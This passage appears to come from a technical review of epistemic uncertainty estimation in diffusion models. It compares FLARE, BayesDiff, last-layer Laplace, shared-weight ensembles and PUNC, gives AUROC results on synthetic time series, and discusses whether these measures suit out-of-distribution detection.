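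Gupta and colleagues argue that many existing measures mix epistemic uncertainty with the randomness of the sampling process. Jazbec and colleagues describe BayesDiff as an epistemic measure, for example, while Gupta and colleagues say it measures total variability. Their own method, FLARE, holds the sampling noise fixed and calculates how uncertainty about the weights affects the result. Each denoising step contributes

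b² J Σ Jᵀ

to the variance. J records how the network's output responds to each weight, Σ is the covariance of the weights under the posterior, and b is a constant for that step. The full calculation is too expensive for a large network, so FLARE uses a random sample of weights from all the layers.

Researchers tested FLARE on three kinds of synthetic time series. For sine waves, they kept the least uncertain half of the generated samples, and for chirps, whose frequency changes over time, the least uncertain quarter. They then trained a second network to tell the samples they kept from the training data and reported its AUROC.

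| Time series | BayesDiff | Last-layer Laplace | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves | 0.615 | 0.581 | 0.500 |
| Chirps | 0.662 | 0.589 | 0.535 |
| Damped sine waves | 0.686 | 0.775 | 0.509 |

Here 0.5 is the best result, because it means the second network cannot distinguish generated samples from training data, whereas in the CIFAR-10 test it means the detector has failed. FLARE does best on all three, although Gupta and colleagues report its gain on damped sine waves inconsistently. Filtering removed 85% of the second network's advantage over guessing according to their table, but 76% according to their text.

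One of their illustrations comes closer to OOD detection. The training data form nine clusters on a two-dimensional grid, and the diffusion model sometimes generates points between them. FLARE gives these points high uncertainty, while BayesDiff gives them low uncertainty. These points are similar to the blended CIFAR-10 images in the 2019 test, but the model generated them itself.

Other methods assign uncertainty to the instruction instead of the image. *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks* (2024), by Berry, Brando and Meger, uses five diffusion models that generate images from ImageNet labels and share all their weights except those that represent the label. Each model therefore has only 512,000 weights to train instead of 456 million, which cuts training time by 87%.

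The five models can share the early denoising steps and then branch. The estimated uncertainty grows with distance from the branching point and levels off at ln 5, or about 1.609 nats. It reaches this ceiling when an image is enough to identify exactly which of the five models produced it. If several labels reach the ceiling, the estimate cannot rank them. According to Jazbec and colleagues, this work does not cover using the uncertainty to find poor images.

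Jazbec and colleagues describe PUNC, a 2024 method by Franchi and colleagues for text-to-image models. PUNC captions the generated image and measures how well the caption matches the original prompt. A poor match may mean that the model cannot depict what the prompt describes, but it may also mean that the prompt is vague or the caption is wrong, so the match alone doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty.

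None of these checks measures AUROC on OOD images. Jazbec and colleagues judge their measure by the quality of the images that remain after filtering, and Gupta and colleagues by whether the remaining samples resemble the training data. Jazbec and colleagues' measure applies to the random noise from which the model generates an image, so it can't be used directly in the CIFAR-10 test. To score an existing photograph, one would first have to find noise from which the model reproduces it, for example by running a deterministic sampler backwards. If the model can't reproduce the photograph accurately, the measured uncertainty would be for a different image.
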